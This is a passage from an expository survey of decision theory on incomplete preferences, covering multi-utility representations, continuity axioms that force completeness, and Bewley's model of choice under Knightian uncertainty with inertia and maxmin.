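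Together with Independence and mixture continuity, countable domination guarantees a representation in any dimension. It also meets the objection to Shapley and Baucells' condition, because it refers only to the agent's preferences. But it is not necessary. Suppose each option has an infinite sequence of scores, which can be any numbers, and an agent weakly prefers one option to another when it is at least as high on every score. The scores themselves are a multi-utility representation, but countable domination fails. We can extend any countable list of improvements to include every whole-number multiple of each, and the list will still be countable. We can then construct an improvement that exceeds the first item of the longer list on the first score, the second item on the second score, and so on. Nothing on the longer list covers this improvement, so no multiple of anything on the original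 list does either. McCarthy and colleagues know of no informative condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

Leonetti obtains a similar division for lotteries that each have finitely many outcomes, drawn from a set that may be infinite. If that set is countable, a preorder has a multi-utility representation exactly when it satisfies Independence and a version of closedness for sequences. For every uncountable set, some preorder satisfies both conditions but has no such representation.

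This is compatible with the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which covers uncountable sets such as an interval of money, because the two results use different definitions of convergence for lotteries. For Dubra and colleagues, getting 1/n dollars for sure approaches getting nothing for sure as n grows. Leonetti requires expected utility to converge for every utility function, including one that jumps as soon as the agent has any money, so on his definition these lotteries do not approach getting nothing. Fewer sequences converge on his definition, so his continuity condition restricts preferences less. Under a stronger continuity condition, he recovers a representation for outcome sets of any size, using utility functions that are zero at all but countably many outcomes.

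None of this affects an agent choosing among lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. If its preferences are transitive and satisfy Independence and mixture continuity, they have a multi-utility representation.

### Functions that respect every strict preference

The functions in a multi-utility representation need not be Aumann utilities. For example, pay is the same for A and D, although the agent strictly prefers A to D. Someone who maximised pay on the menu {A, D} could therefore choose D, which is not maximal.

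Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, showed that under the conditions of Dubra and colleagues we can always choose a set consisting only of Aumann utilities. To construct it, we take one Aumann utility w and replace each function u in the original set by u + w, u + w/2, u + w/3 and so on. If p is strictly preferred to q, every new function ranks p above q, because w does and u never ranks p below q. And if every new function ranks p at least as high as q, then so does u, because the added multiple of w shrinks towards zero. McCarthy and colleagues use a similar argument to show that preferences with a multi-utility representation and at least one Aumann utility always have a representation by Aumann utilities alone.

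For the running example, this gives functions such as fulfilment + pay/n for every whole number n, along with the corresponding functions for pay. We cannot stop at n = 100, because giving up one unit of fulfilment for 100 units of pay would then have at least as much utility as refusing the trade, according to every function in the set. The agent has a gap between these two options, as it does for any amount of pay. Evren proved that no compact set of Aumann utilities, and so no finite one, can be a multi-utility representation unless the preferences are complete or contain no strict preference at all.

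He therefore proposes a different reading of the set, on which the agent strictly prefers p to q when every function ranks p strictly higher, and is indifferent between them when every function ranks them equally. Under suitable continuity conditions, a compact set can represent preferences in this way, and each function in it is an Aumann utility. The advantage is that, if the menu contains all mixtures of its members and the set contains all averages of its functions, an option is maximal exactly when it maximises some function in the set. The lottery at the top of the disc-shaped menu, with expected scores (3,3), can now be selected, because fulfilment counts as an Aumann utility and this lottery maximises it.

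But it selects that lottery only because the agent has become less decisive. On Evren's reading of the set {pay, fulfilment}, the agent no longer prefers A to D, A+ to C or B+ to C, since each of these pairs ties on one score. Evren acknowledges this loss as a normative disadvantage but considers it acceptable in a representation used as an analytical tool. The reading is hard to accept as an account of what the agent should prefer, because a job in law with a little fulfilment is surely better than an equally paid job with none.

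### Giving up transitivity as well

*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2019) shows that any reflexive relation satisfying Independence has an expected utility representation, even if it violates completeness, transitivity and continuity all at once. The representation is a collection of sets of utility functions, called coalitions. The agent weakly prefers p to q if and only if every coalition contains at least one function that assigns p at least as much expected utility as q.

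For lotteries with finitely many outcomes each, the proof is short. Each change the agent rejects is assigned a coalition, made up of all utility functions that give that change a negative value. This coalition blocks the rejected change by construction. It doesn't block any approved change, because an approved change is never a positive multiple of a rejected one, so some utility function gives the rejected change a negative value and the approved one a value of zero or more. The proof uses no limits, which is why Leonetti could prove the result for outcome sets of any size.

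The multi-utility theorem is the special case in which every coalition contains one utility function. At the other extreme, there is a single coalition of many functions, and the agent weakly prefers one option to another if at least one function ranks the first at least as high as the second. Hara and colleagues show that the resulting preferences are complete, and that strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be.

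Putting pay and fulfilment into one coalition shows the difference. The agent now weakly prefers A to B because of pay and B to A because of fulfilment, so it is indifferent between them. It is indifferent between A+ and B for the same reasons. But it strictly prefers A+ to A, since A+ is higher on both pay and fulfilment. The agent therefore meets the mild sweetening test for a gap, although it has none. The test identifies gaps only if we can assume that indifference is transitive, and an observer who doubts this needs other evidence.

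Hara and colleagues apply the theory to preference reversal, which psychologists have observed since the 1960s. Many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but demand more money to give up the unlikely one. Accommodating this pattern requires dropping transitivity, but it is compatible with the other axioms of expected utility (Independence, continuity and completeness) and with the absence of strict cycles.

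### Selves, trade-offs or a calculating device

Hara and colleagues interpret the functions as several "rational selves" that make up the agent, each with complete preferences, and interpret a weak preference as unanimity among them. Leonetti reports that Dubra and colleagues suggest the agent is unsure of its future tastes, with one function for each taste it may turn out to have. Leonetti adds cases in which the functions represent real people affected by a public policy, or the price, safety, fuel efficiency and style of a car.

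Evren sets a stricter standard for an inner self. A function describes a possible self only if the agent might actually act to maximise it, so maximising it must never lead to an option the agent would reject. Pay fails this test because maximising it permits choosing D when A is available. Evren concludes that the representation of Dubra and colleagues is more like a group of distinct individuals who follow the Pareto rule, under which the group prefers an option if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. Gorno's result weakens this objection because it lets us replace pay and fulfilment with functions that pass the test, but we then need infinitely many selves for an agent whose preferences rest on two scores.

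The uniqueness result raises a more general difficulty for interpreting the functions as selves. The same preferences can be represented by a set of two functions, by those two plus their sum, or by Gorno's infinite set, so the preferences don't determine how many selves there are or how strongly each one feels. The coalitions are even less like a psychological description, because the proof constructs one for every comparison the agent rejects.

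Outside the setting of lotteries, a multi-utility representation is even easier to construct. Given any preorder, each option z defines a function that is 1 for options weakly preferred to z and 0 for all others. These functions always form a multi-utility representation. If x ≽ y, transitivity ensures that x scores at least as high as y on every function. If x ≽ y is false, the function for y is 0 at x and 1 at y. In the running example this gives six functions, one for each outcome. The function for D only marks which outcomes are at least as good as D, so nobody would call it a self. In 2011, Özgür Evren and Efe Ok asked the harder question of when the functions can also be continuous.

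Given Independence, the preferences determine the cone. In the running example, the cone represents the exchange rates between pay and fulfilment that the agent has not ruled out. These are all possible rates in the original version, but only those between one half and two in the version with rough exchange rates. This supports reading the set as a description of unresolved trade-offs, though it does not imply that the agent began with a list of scores and failed to weigh them, since the theorem derives the functions from preferences alone. Aryal takes this reading furthest and treats the whole cone as the agent's utility, with each function as one of its projections onto the number line.

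The utility functions can still represent people if we have identified those people independently. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) consider individuals who each have complete preferences and form coalitions whose preferences may be incomplete. They assume that if two disjoint coalitions both prefer x to y, their union does too. They also assume that some pairs of individuals have complete joint preferences, which requires each such pair to have settled how much of one member's utility offsets a unit of the other's. They show that these rates must satisfy a "no arbitrage" condition, as exchange rates between currencies must. The units of utility here carry information about the group that an isolated agent's preferences could never supply.

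## When continuity and Independence force preferences to be complete

The multi-utility theorem requires a continuity condition on weak preference. An agent with incomplete preferences cannot also satisfy the matching condition on strict preference, the Archimedean axiom, although the two conditions are interchangeable in the standard theory. If a preorder over lotteries contains at least one strict preference and satisfies Independence, mixture continuity and the Archimedean axiom, it is complete.

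### Two continuity conditions

Both conditions concern how an agent compares the mixture "x with probability p, otherwise y" with z as p runs from 0 to 1, where x, y and z are lotteries.

- Mixture continuity: the values of p at which the agent weakly prefers the mixture to z form a closed set, one that contains its own limits.
- The Archimedean axiom: if the agent strictly prefers y to z, it still strictly prefers the mixture to z when p is small enough. Given Independence, the values of p at which it strictly prefers the mixture form an open set, one with some room around each of its members.

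If preferences are complete, the agent fails to weakly prefer the mixture to z exactly when it strictly prefers z to the mixture. A set is closed exactly when its complement is open, so the two conditions are equivalent given Independence.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can satisfy mixture continuity but violate the Archimedean axiom. The agent in the running example satisfies mixture continuity because it requires expected scores to be at least as high, and such inequalities still hold in the limit. It prefers A, at (4,1), to D, at (4,0). If we mix B into A with probability p, the expected scores become (4 − 3p, 1 + 3p), and the first is below 4 for every positive p. Even at p = 0.001 the scores are (3.997, 1.003), so the agent has a gap between this lottery and D. Any positive chance of B therefore removes the preference over D, which violates the Archimedean axiom.

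Other preferences are sturdier. Mixing B into A+ with probability p gives (5 − 4p, 2 + 2p), which the agent prefers to A until p passes ¼. Preferences are fragile when the two options tie on one score, as with A over D, A+ over C and B+ over C. Narrowing the gaps in the agent's preferences makes different preferences fragile. The agent with exchange rates between one half and two has a sturdy preference for A over D. But it also prefers A+ to B, and these tie when fulfilment has double weight, so mixing any chance of D into A+ destroys that preference.

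### Schmeidler's theorem

The conflict also arises without lotteries. In *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, Schmeidler (1971) considered a connected space of options, which is a space whose only subsets that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole space. He proved that a preorder with at least one strict preference on such a space must be complete if, for every option, the sets of weakly better and weakly worse options are closed and the sets of strictly better and strictly worse options are open.

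The proof has two steps, which Giarlotta and Watson (2020) separate in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*. Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y, and consider the set of options that are strictly better than y or strictly worse than x. This set is open. Replacing "strictly" with "weakly" adds no options, because an option indifferent to y is strictly worse than x, and an option indifferent to x is strictly better than y. So the set is also closed, and since it contains x, it is the whole space.

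Now suppose there is a gap between v and w. By the first step, v is strictly better than y or strictly worse than x. We treat the first case; the second is symmetric. By the first step applied to v and y, w is strictly better than y or strictly worse than v. The gap rules out the latter, so y is strictly worse than both v and w. The set of options strictly worse than both is open. It is also the set of options weakly worse than both, because an option weakly worse than both and indifferent to one of them would make v and w comparable. The set is therefore closed as well, so it contains every option, including v, which is impossible because v cannot be strictly worse than itself.

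Giarlotta and Watson also show that we can use the preferences to define which sets are open and closed, instead of assuming this in advance. For each option, we declare the sets of strictly better and strictly worse options open, and the sets of weakly better and weakly worse options closed. If the resulting space is connected, any preorder with at least one strict preference is complete.

### The result for lotteries

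Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, adapted the theorem to expected utility theory. He showed that if a preorder on lotteries over finitely many outcomes satisfies Independence and contains at least one strict preference, then any two of mixture continuity, the Archimedean axiom and completeness imply the third.

Lotteries form a connected space, since a line of mixtures joins any two of them. But the two axioms apply to one line at a time, whereas Schmeidler's conditions concern every direction at once. In the working-paper version, Dubra (2010) uses Independence to derive Schmeidler's conditions from the axioms. With six outcomes, a lottery can change in five independent directions, or ten counting their reverses. By the Archimedean axiom, a strict preference survives a small enough change in each of the ten, and the smallest of the ten margins is positive and works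 for all of them. Independence then extends the preference to all the directions in between.

This argument fails when there are infinitely many directions, because infinitely many positive margins may have no positive minimum. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, proved the result without any limit on dimension, so it covers lotteries over a continuum of sums of money. Their proof considers one line at a time, and the running example illustrates its main idea.

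By Independence, we can again describe preferences as approvals of changes. The agent strictly approves of (1,1), the change from A to A+, and has a gap over (−3,3), the change from A to B. Mixture continuity ensures that on the straight line from the first change to the second, there is a last change the agent approves of. Here it is (0,1.5), a quarter of the way along. If the agent strictly approved of this change, then by the Archimedean axiom it would also approve of changes slightly further along. An agent that satisfied both axioms would therefore have to be indifferent about (0,1.5), a gain of 1.5 units of fulfilment. By the same argument, moving from (1,1) towards the opposite change, (3,−3), it would have to be indifferent about (1.5,0). By Independence it would then be indifferent about their sum, (1.5,1.5), which is a contradiction because this is one and a half times a change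 it strictly approves of. The same steps lead to a contradiction from any strict preference and any gap.

Many authors state the Archimedean axiom in a weaker form, which applies only when the third lottery is worse than the other two. It says that nothing is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it undoes a preference. McCarthy and Mikkola show that mixture continuity and this weaker axiom together still allow some incomplete preferences, but only if an agent that can compare x with y and y with z can also compare x with z. The lotteries then fall into separate groups, with a complete ranking within each group and no comparisons between groups.

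One such agent compares two jobs only if they are equally fulfilling, and then by pay. Among the six outcomes, it ranks A+ against C and has gaps between all the other pairs. It could not prefer a job scoring (4,4) to both A and B, although that job pays as well as the law and is as fulfilling as poetry. McCarthy and Mikkola point out that people who find two options hard to compare can usually think of something better than both, so their preferences do not form such islands.

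### Weakening Independence and changing the options

Giving up Independence does not make room for incomplete preferences if both continuity conditions remain. Karni and Safra (2015), in *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity*, obtained Dubra's result from betweenness, the weaker axiom that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, and separately from another weak axiom, cone-monotonicity. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, then derived completeness without any such axiom. They also relaxed transitivity, requiring only that indifference be transitive and that a strict preference carry over from an option to anything indifferent to it. With both continuity conditions and one strict preference, the agent's preferences must be both complete and fully transitive. McCarthy and Mikkola's suggestion that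 the clash might supply a new argument against Independence now looks weak, because an agent that abandoned Independence but kept both continuity conditions would still have complete preferences.

Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, proved a converse to Schmeidler's theorem. If every preorder that meets his conditions on a given space of options is complete, the space must be connected. Every disconnected space therefore has an incomplete preorder that meets his conditions, including continuity.

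The six outcomes of the running example illustrate this. On their own they are isolated points, so every set of them is both open and closed, and the agent meets all of Schmeidler's conditions despite its nine gaps. The conflict arises only when lotteries fill in the space between the outcomes. Even a disconnected space can force completeness, however. Khan and Uyanık show that if the space consists of several connected pieces, one strict preference within each piece and one comparison between each pair of pieces are enough.

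### Keeping weak preference closed

An agent with gaps must therefore violate at least one of the two continuity conditions. The multi-utility theorem assumes mixture continuity and drops the Archimedean axiom. Galaabaatar and colleagues call the resulting preferences fragile, because some strict preference, like the one for A over D, turns into a gap under arbitrarily small changes. They adapt the idea from Gerasimou's *On continuity of incomplete preferences* (2013) and prove that every preorder with gaps, at least one strict preference and mixture continuity is fragile, whether or not it satisfies Independence.

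*Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) studies maximal domains. A maximal domain is a set of options that the agent ranks completely and that we cannot enlarge without introducing a gap. In the running example, one such set contains the mixtures of D with A and of A with A+, along with every lottery that has the same expected scores as one of these mixtures. Expected scores in this set rise continuously from (4,0) through (4,1) to (5,2). Any lottery with expected scores off this path has a gap with some lottery in the set.

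Gorno and Rivello prove that every maximal domain is connected if the space of options is compact, weak preference is closed in Schmeidler's sense, the options indifferent to any given option form a connected set, and there are no jumps. A jump is a strict preference for x over y with no option strictly between them. The preferences in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues always meet these conditions. Independence rules out jumps, for instance, because an even chance of x or y lies strictly between the two. So any two lotteries that an agent with these preferences can compare belong to a connected set that the agent ranks completely.

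Without lotteries, a multi-utility representation does not guarantee this. Gorno and Rivello give an example in which the options are the numbers from −1 to 1, and option x has utilities 1 − x² and x − x². Option 1 scores (0,0) and option −1 scores (0,−2), so the agent prefers 1 to −1. But every option strictly between them has a higher first utility than option 1, so the agent does not prefer 1 to any of them. The agent therefore ranks option 1 above option −1 but ranks no other option between the two.

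### Keeping strict preference open

The alternative is to start from strict preference and require it to be open. Evren's reading of the set {pay, fulfilment} does this, since the agent then strictly prefers one lottery to another only when both expected scores are higher. Its preference for A+ over A persists under any small change, but it has a gap between A and D. Mixing A+ into A with probability p gives (4 + p, 1 + p), which the agent prefers to D for every positive p. At p = 0 the mixture is just A, which the agent does not prefer to D, so mixture continuity fails.

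Galaabaatar and colleagues call such preferences flimsy, meaning that two options can be incomparable even though arbitrarily close substitutes for them are comparable. Fragility is the opposite problem. A fragile agent prefers A to D but loses that preference when the chance of B is one in a million, whereas a flimsy agent has no preference between A and D but gains one when the chance of A+ is one in a million. Flimsiness seems harder to accept here, since A is plainly better than D.

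Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, avoids this choice by changing how strict and weak preference are related. All the theorems above assume that x is strictly preferred to y when x is weakly preferred to y and y is not weakly preferred to x. Karni instead uses a definition he had proposed with Tsogbadral Galaabaatar, in which x is weakly preferred to y if everything strictly preferred to x is also strictly preferred to y. Under this definition, weak preference can be incomplete and still have all the continuity properties of complete preferences.

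On this definition, the agent that requires both scores to be higher weakly prefers A to D, since any lottery that beats (4,1) on both scores also beats (4,0). It does not weakly prefer D to A, because a lottery scoring (4.25, 0.5) beats D but not A. But it does not strictly prefer A to D. The definition therefore has the drawback of adding a fifth relation to the two strict preferences, indifference and the gap: weak preference in one direction only, without strict preference.

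### Giving up continuity altogether

A more radical response keeps Independence and drops every continuity condition. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, show that a representation still exists. Each option receives one or more lists of numbers, and each number is a probability-weighted average, like an expected utility. Two options are ranked on a list by the first entry where they differ, as words are ordered in a dictionary. The agent weakly prefers one option to another when the first ranks at least as high on every list. If every list has a single entry, this is an ordinary multi-utility representation.

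For example, someone might have one list with survival first and pay second, and another with survival first and fulfilment second. This person never trades safety for anything else, and has a preference gap between two equally safe jobs when one pays more and the other is more fulfilling.

McCarthy and colleagues motivate this structure with cases in which continuity looks doubtful even for complete preferences. Many writers think that a rational person may prefer a comfortable status quo to a gamble between an extra dollar and being tortured to death, however unlikely the torture. That preference violates even the weaker Archimedean axiom. A similar preference violates mixture continuity. A person might prefer torture with any chance of escape to torture plus a dollar, but would not prefer torture alone to torture plus a dollar.

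The person with two lists must give up any amount of pay and fulfilment for the smallest reduction in the risk of death, whereas most people will risk crossing a road to save a dollar. No single expected utility function can respect all of this person's strict preferences, so this person can no longer use Aumann's method of choosing.

### Whether this is an argument for completeness

McCarthy and Mikkola describe their theorem as an impossibility result. One response they consider is that the theorem gives a new normative argument for completeness where the case for both continuity conditions is strong enough. The premises have some appeal. Galaabaatar and colleagues quote Aumann as finding the two conditions "equally plausible", and McCarthy and Mikkola agree.

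But our intuitions about continuity come mostly from complete preferences, so we cannot use them to decide which condition to keep. Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, describe how the word "continuity" covers several conditions, including closedness of the whole relation, closedness of the sets above and below each option, and closedness along lines of mixtures. Gerasimou points out that versions which are equivalent for complete preferences are no longer equivalent when preferences are incomplete. Given Independence, Aumann's condition is equivalent to the other two for complete preferences but, as McCarthy and colleagues note, weaker than both in general.

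The usual reason for the Archimedean axiom is also much weaker when preferences are incomplete. In a complete ranking, a minute chance of B could undo the preference for A over D only if B were immeasurably worse than A. In the running example, B is not worse than A. The agent never comes to prefer D, however large the chance of B, but stops having a preference because D now pays slightly more. Losing the preference over 0.003 units of pay may seem an overreaction, but it happens because the agent refuses every exchange rate between pay and fulfilment. An agent with rough exchange rates does not have this problem.

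Someone who finds both continuity conditions more certain than any example of a gap can accept the argument for completeness. Others can take the examples of gaps as reason to doubt that both conditions hold. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that the intuitions behind the continuity conditions may be unreliable, because those intuitions are very similar and the case against completeness is strong. The theorems do not favour either response, and the mild sweetening cases give at least as much reason to accept gaps as there is to accept both conditions.

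The theorems are more damaging to the view that continuity is a technicality. Khan and Uyanık quote Wakker's 1988 remark that topological assumptions are "by themselves" merely technical and have no empirical implications. Schmeidler had already observed that such assumptions may imply "a very restrictive condition of plausible nature". The two remarks are compatible. No finite set of observations can refute the Archimedean axiom alone, because an agent that loses its preference at p = 0.001 might have kept it at some smaller p that nobody tested. The same is true of mixture continuity. Together, however, the two conditions rule out every gap in a preorder over lotteries that has a strict preference. If we know that an agent's preferences over lotteries form a preorder, one strict preference and one gap show that it violates at least one of the conditions, though not which one.

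## Bewley's model: gaps that come from unsettled probabilities

The agents so far knew the probabilities but could not rank some of the outcomes. An agent can also have gaps in its preferences because it ranks all the outcomes but does not know how likely they are. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) turned this distinction into a theory of choice by dropping completeness. The paper had circulated as a working paper since 1986.

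On the standard view, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a rational agent acts as if it assigned each event a single probability, so Knight's distinction makes no difference to its choices. Bewley doubted one consequence of this view. If two people with the same aims and information would make different decisions, they must usually assign different probabilities, and so should be willing to bet with each other. But people often disagree about joint decisions and rarely bet outside casinos and racetracks.

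### Acts and their mixtures

An act is a function from states of the world to lotteries. Each lottery has given probabilities for its outcomes, but the states have no given probabilities. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced this setting in 1963. If there are two states, rain and dry, we can write an act as a pair of utilities, so (10,0) is a bet that gives 10 units of utility if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.

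We mix acts state by state. An even mixture of (10,0) and (0,10) is (5,5), because a coin toss between the two bets has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather. Because prizes are lotteries, we can measure utility on constant acts, which involve only known probabilities, before dealing with the unknown ones.

### One utility function and a set of probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues state a version of Bewley's theorem for weak preference, with these axioms:

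- Weak preference is a preorder with at least one strict preference.
- Completeness for constant acts: the agent has no gaps between them.
- Monotonicity: if f gives a result at least as good as g's in every state, the agent weakly prefers f to g.
- Independence and mixture continuity, as for lotteries but applied to mixtures of acts.

An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set P of probability distributions over the states such that, for all acts f and g,

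f ≽ g if and only if Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ Eₚ[u(g)] for every p in P.

The multi-utility theorem has one known probability distribution and many utility functions, whereas this theorem has one utility function and many distributions. (Other models allow many of both.) There is only one utility function here because the theorem assumes completeness for constant acts. This assumption excludes someone who cannot choose between law and poetry, since those careers are constant acts, so any remaining gaps in preference must come from uncertainty about the state.

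The proof begins with constant acts, where the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives u. Each act then becomes a list of utilities, one for each state, and Independence again gives a convex cone of approved changes. Each linear function that defines this cone assigns a weight to utility in each state. Monotonicity ensures that no weight is negative, so dividing a function's weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. The preferences determine P uniquely, and they determine u except for its zero point and unit.

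With two states, a probability sets an exchange rate between utility in one state and utility in the other. If the chance of rain is p, a unit of utility when it rains is worth p/(1 − p) units when it is dry. We can therefore read the two scores in the running example as utilities in the two states, so that A = (4,1) gives a utility of 4 if it rains and 1 if it is dry. An agent that allows every probability of rain from 0 to 1 then has exactly the nine gaps in the original table.

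Bewley's own version starts from strict preference. The agent strictly prefers f to g when f has a higher expected utility under every distribution, and the set of acts strictly better than a given act is open. Gilboa and colleagues instead keep weak preference closed. These are the two ways to avoid the conflict between continuity conditions.

### A bet on rain

Suppose the agent puts the chance of rain, p, between 0.3 and 0.6 and cannot narrow it further. The bet (10,0) has expected utility 10p, which runs from 3 to 6. The agent prefers the bet to any sure amount below 3 and prefers any sure amount above 6 to the bet. The agent has a gap between the bet and every sure amount strictly between 3 and 6. For example, the bet is better than a sure 4 if p is 0.5, but worse if p is 0.35.

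A small bonus doesn't close the gap. If we add 0.5 to the bet whatever the weather, its expected utility runs from 3.5 to 6.5, a range that still includes the sure 4. The agent strictly prefers the bet with the bonus to the bet without it, so the bonus is a mild sweetening. It would have to exceed 1 for the bet to beat a sure 4 under every distribution.

The same range explains why people with different opinions may not bet with each other. Suppose a second person puts the chance of rain between 0.5 and 0.8. The first person wants more than 6 to sell the bet, and the second will pay less than 5 for it, so they do not trade. If the second person's range were 0.7 to 0.9, both would prefer to trade at any price between 6 and 7. Such a price exists only if one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest.

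### Inertia and the status quo

The theorem describes the agent's preferences but leaves open what it does when it has a gap. Bewley settled this with a separate assumption, inertia, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. What the agent ends up with can then depend on where it starts:

| Status quo | Offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| sure 2 | bet | bet |
| sure 4 | bet | sure 4 |
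| bet | sure 4 | bet |
| bet | sure 7 | sure 7 |

In the middle rows, the agent has the same two options but chooses differently. Another agent with the same preferences might accept any offer that is not worse than what it has. It would exchange a sure 4 for the bet, and the bet for a sure 4. Its preferences also satisfy all the axioms, so the theorem cannot imply inertia. Bewley accepts this, calling inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality".

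Inertia protects the agent from one kind of exploitation. Suppose it has the bet with the 0.5 bonus and is unexpectedly offered a sure 4 for it, and then the plain bet for the 4. Accepting both offers would lose it the bonus, but an agent with inertia refuses the 4 because it does not prefer the 4 to the bet it has. More generally, each surprise offer it accepts is strictly better than what it had before, so by transitivity it cannot end up with something worse than it started with. If the agent foresees the offers, Bewley instead assumes that it follows an undominated plan, meaning that there is no other available plan it prefers.

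The status quo is harder to identify when an agent plans its whole life in advance. Bewley gives three versions of inertia. In the strictest, a new option is one the agent had given probability zero, and the status quo is whatever the agent had planned to do. In another, the agent foresees new options but plans to use one only if using it is better than leaving it out. Bewley proves that an undominated plan of this kind exists if the new options are suitably independent of one another. The loosest version covers options that the agent could have anticipated but did not think about.

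The loosest version can lead to a worse choice than necessary. In Bewley's example, a person is deciding how much to borrow against next year's income. The chance of a low income lies between 1/6 and 1/3, and there is a small chance that someone will offer insurance against it. The borrower ignores the possible offer and chooses the loan that would be best if the chance of a low income were 1/3. If the insurance then becomes available, buying it is not better under every probability in the range, so the borrower stays uninsured. But borrowing slightly more at the start, with a plan to buy some insurance if possible, would have been better under every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer was. Bewley therefore defends this version only for people who cannot plan for everything.

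Bewley thought inertia might explain why many insurance markets do not exist and why wages are rigid. Two people with identical preferences can settle on different options and stay with them, so their preferences alone do not predict their choices. Bewley conceded this indeterminacy may be a defect of the theory, but suspected it may also be a real feature of behaviour.

### Completing the ranking with the worst case

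The two relations that Gilboa and colleagues give the agent remove the dependence on a status quo. In this setting, the incomplete relation follows the unanimity rule. The complete relation ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions, a rule known as maxmin that Gilboa and Schmeidler had axiomatised in 1989. On their own, the axioms for the two relations allow them to use different sets of distributions. Two further axioms make the sets identical:

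- Consistency: if the incomplete relation ranks f at least as high as g, so does the complete relation.
- Caution: if the incomplete relation does not rank g at least as high as a constant act f, the complete relation ranks f at least as high as g.

The rain bet shows how these axioms lead the agent to value an act by its worst case. Under every distribution, the bet is at least as good as a sure 3, so by Consistency the complete relation ranks it at least as high as 3. For any sure amount above 3, the bet is worse under some distribution, so by Caution the complete relation ranks that amount at least as high as the bet. By continuity, the bet is exactly as good as a sure 3, its lowest expected utility. By the same argument, every act is exactly as good as its lowest expected utility received for sure, so the agent can rank acts by these amounts. The agent now chooses a sure 4 over the bet,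 whichever of the two it starts with.

The complete relation violates Independence. The agent prefers a sure 3.5 to the bet on rain. Mixing each evenly with (0,10), a bet on dry weather, turns the bet on rain into a sure 5 and the sure 3.5 into an act with a lowest expected utility of 3.75, so the preference reverses. Gilboa and colleagues accept this because the agent preferred the sure 3.5 only by default, for lack of evidence, and they require Independence only of preferences that the agent can justify.

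Maxmin and inertia also lead to different decisions about insurance. Suppose the agent will lose 10 if it rains and can insure fully for 5. Its expected utility ranges from −6 to −3 without insurance and is −5 with it. A maxmin agent buys the policy, but an agent with Bewley's preferences and inertia stays uninsured because −5 lies inside the range.

Gilboa and colleagues show that Caution is an extreme requirement. Their example is an act that pays 1 in every state except one, where it loses a tiny amount. An agent that allows every probability distribution and follows maxmin will choose a sure 0 over this act. They regard Consistency as fundamental but Caution as one option among several. The agent could instead apply maxmin to a smaller set of distributions, or choose one distribution from the set and maximise expected utility. If it chose 0.45 as the chance of rain, it would value the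 bet at 4.5.

The complete relation also loses some strict preferences. In the weak-preference version of the theorem, the agent strictly prefers the bet to a sure 3, because the bet is never worse and is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.3. The complete relation ranks them as equal. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) finds that this conflict between caution and preserving strict preferences arises for a broad class of incomplete preferences. Gilboa and colleagues do not consider the loss serious, because the agent can be sure that the bet is at least as good as 3 but cannot rule out that they are equally good.

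### Does unanimity leave too much unranked?

The less an agent knows about the probabilities, the fewer acts it can rank. If it allows every distribution, it prefers one act to another only when the first is at least as good in every state and better in some. Even with a narrower set of distributions, a slight expected loss under just one of them can prevent a preference. *Variational Bewley Preferences* (Faro, 2014) gives the example of the chair of the US Federal Reserve, who consults economists about a change of policy. Some predict a large gain and others a loss close to zero. Under the unanimity rule, the chair has no preference for the change.

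Faro's remedy is to allow an expected utility loss of up to η(p) under each distribution p. The agent weakly prefers f to g if and only if Eₚ[u(f)] + η(p) ≥ Eₚ[u(g)] for every p. When η(p) = 0, f must have at least as much expected utility as g under p, and when η(p) is infinite, p places no restriction on the preference. Bewley's rule is the case in which η(p) is zero or infinite for every p.

Suppose the limit is 0 for chances of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, and rises steadily to 1 as the chance falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The agent now prefers the rain bet to a sure 4, because the worst predicted loss is 1, at p = 0.3, which is within the limit. The agent also prefers a sure 4 to (−2,8), a bet on dry weather, because that bet is worth 5 at p = 0.3 and the loss is again 1. These preferences are not transitive, because the two losses add up to 2 at p = 0.3, which is too much for the agent to prefer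 the rain bet to the dry-weather bet. It doesn't prefer the dry-weather bet either, since that bet is worth 4 less than the rain bet at p = 0.6, where the limit is 0, so it has a gap between the two.

Faro proves that the extra flexibility requires this failure, because adding either transitivity or Independence to his axioms yields Bewley's rule again. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), which uses Faro's model for individuals' preferences, restates this equivalence. To have fewer gaps while keeping both properties, an agent must narrow its set of probabilities, and it may have no evidence for doing so.

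Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, makes the set of probabilities depend on the stakes. Someone has seen fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black, and considers a bet that is worth taking if the chance of black exceeds 0.4. The evidence may be good enough for a small bet but not for one 100,000 times larger. In Hill's model, the agent has a nested family of sets, and higher stakes require a larger set, which represents beliefs the agent holds with more confidence.

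Suppose the agent uses the range 0.4 to 0.5 for small stakes and 0.3 to 0.6 for large ones. It prefers the rain bet to a sure 3.5, because the bet is worth at least 4. If we multiply all the payoffs by a million, the bet is worth between 3 and 6 million, and the agent has a gap between it and a sure 3.5 million. Independence would require the same preference in both cases, because scaling an act down is the same as mixing it with a sure 0. Hill keeps a weaker condition, under which the agent may lose its preference as the stakes rise but may not reverse it. He weakens transitivity in a similar way.

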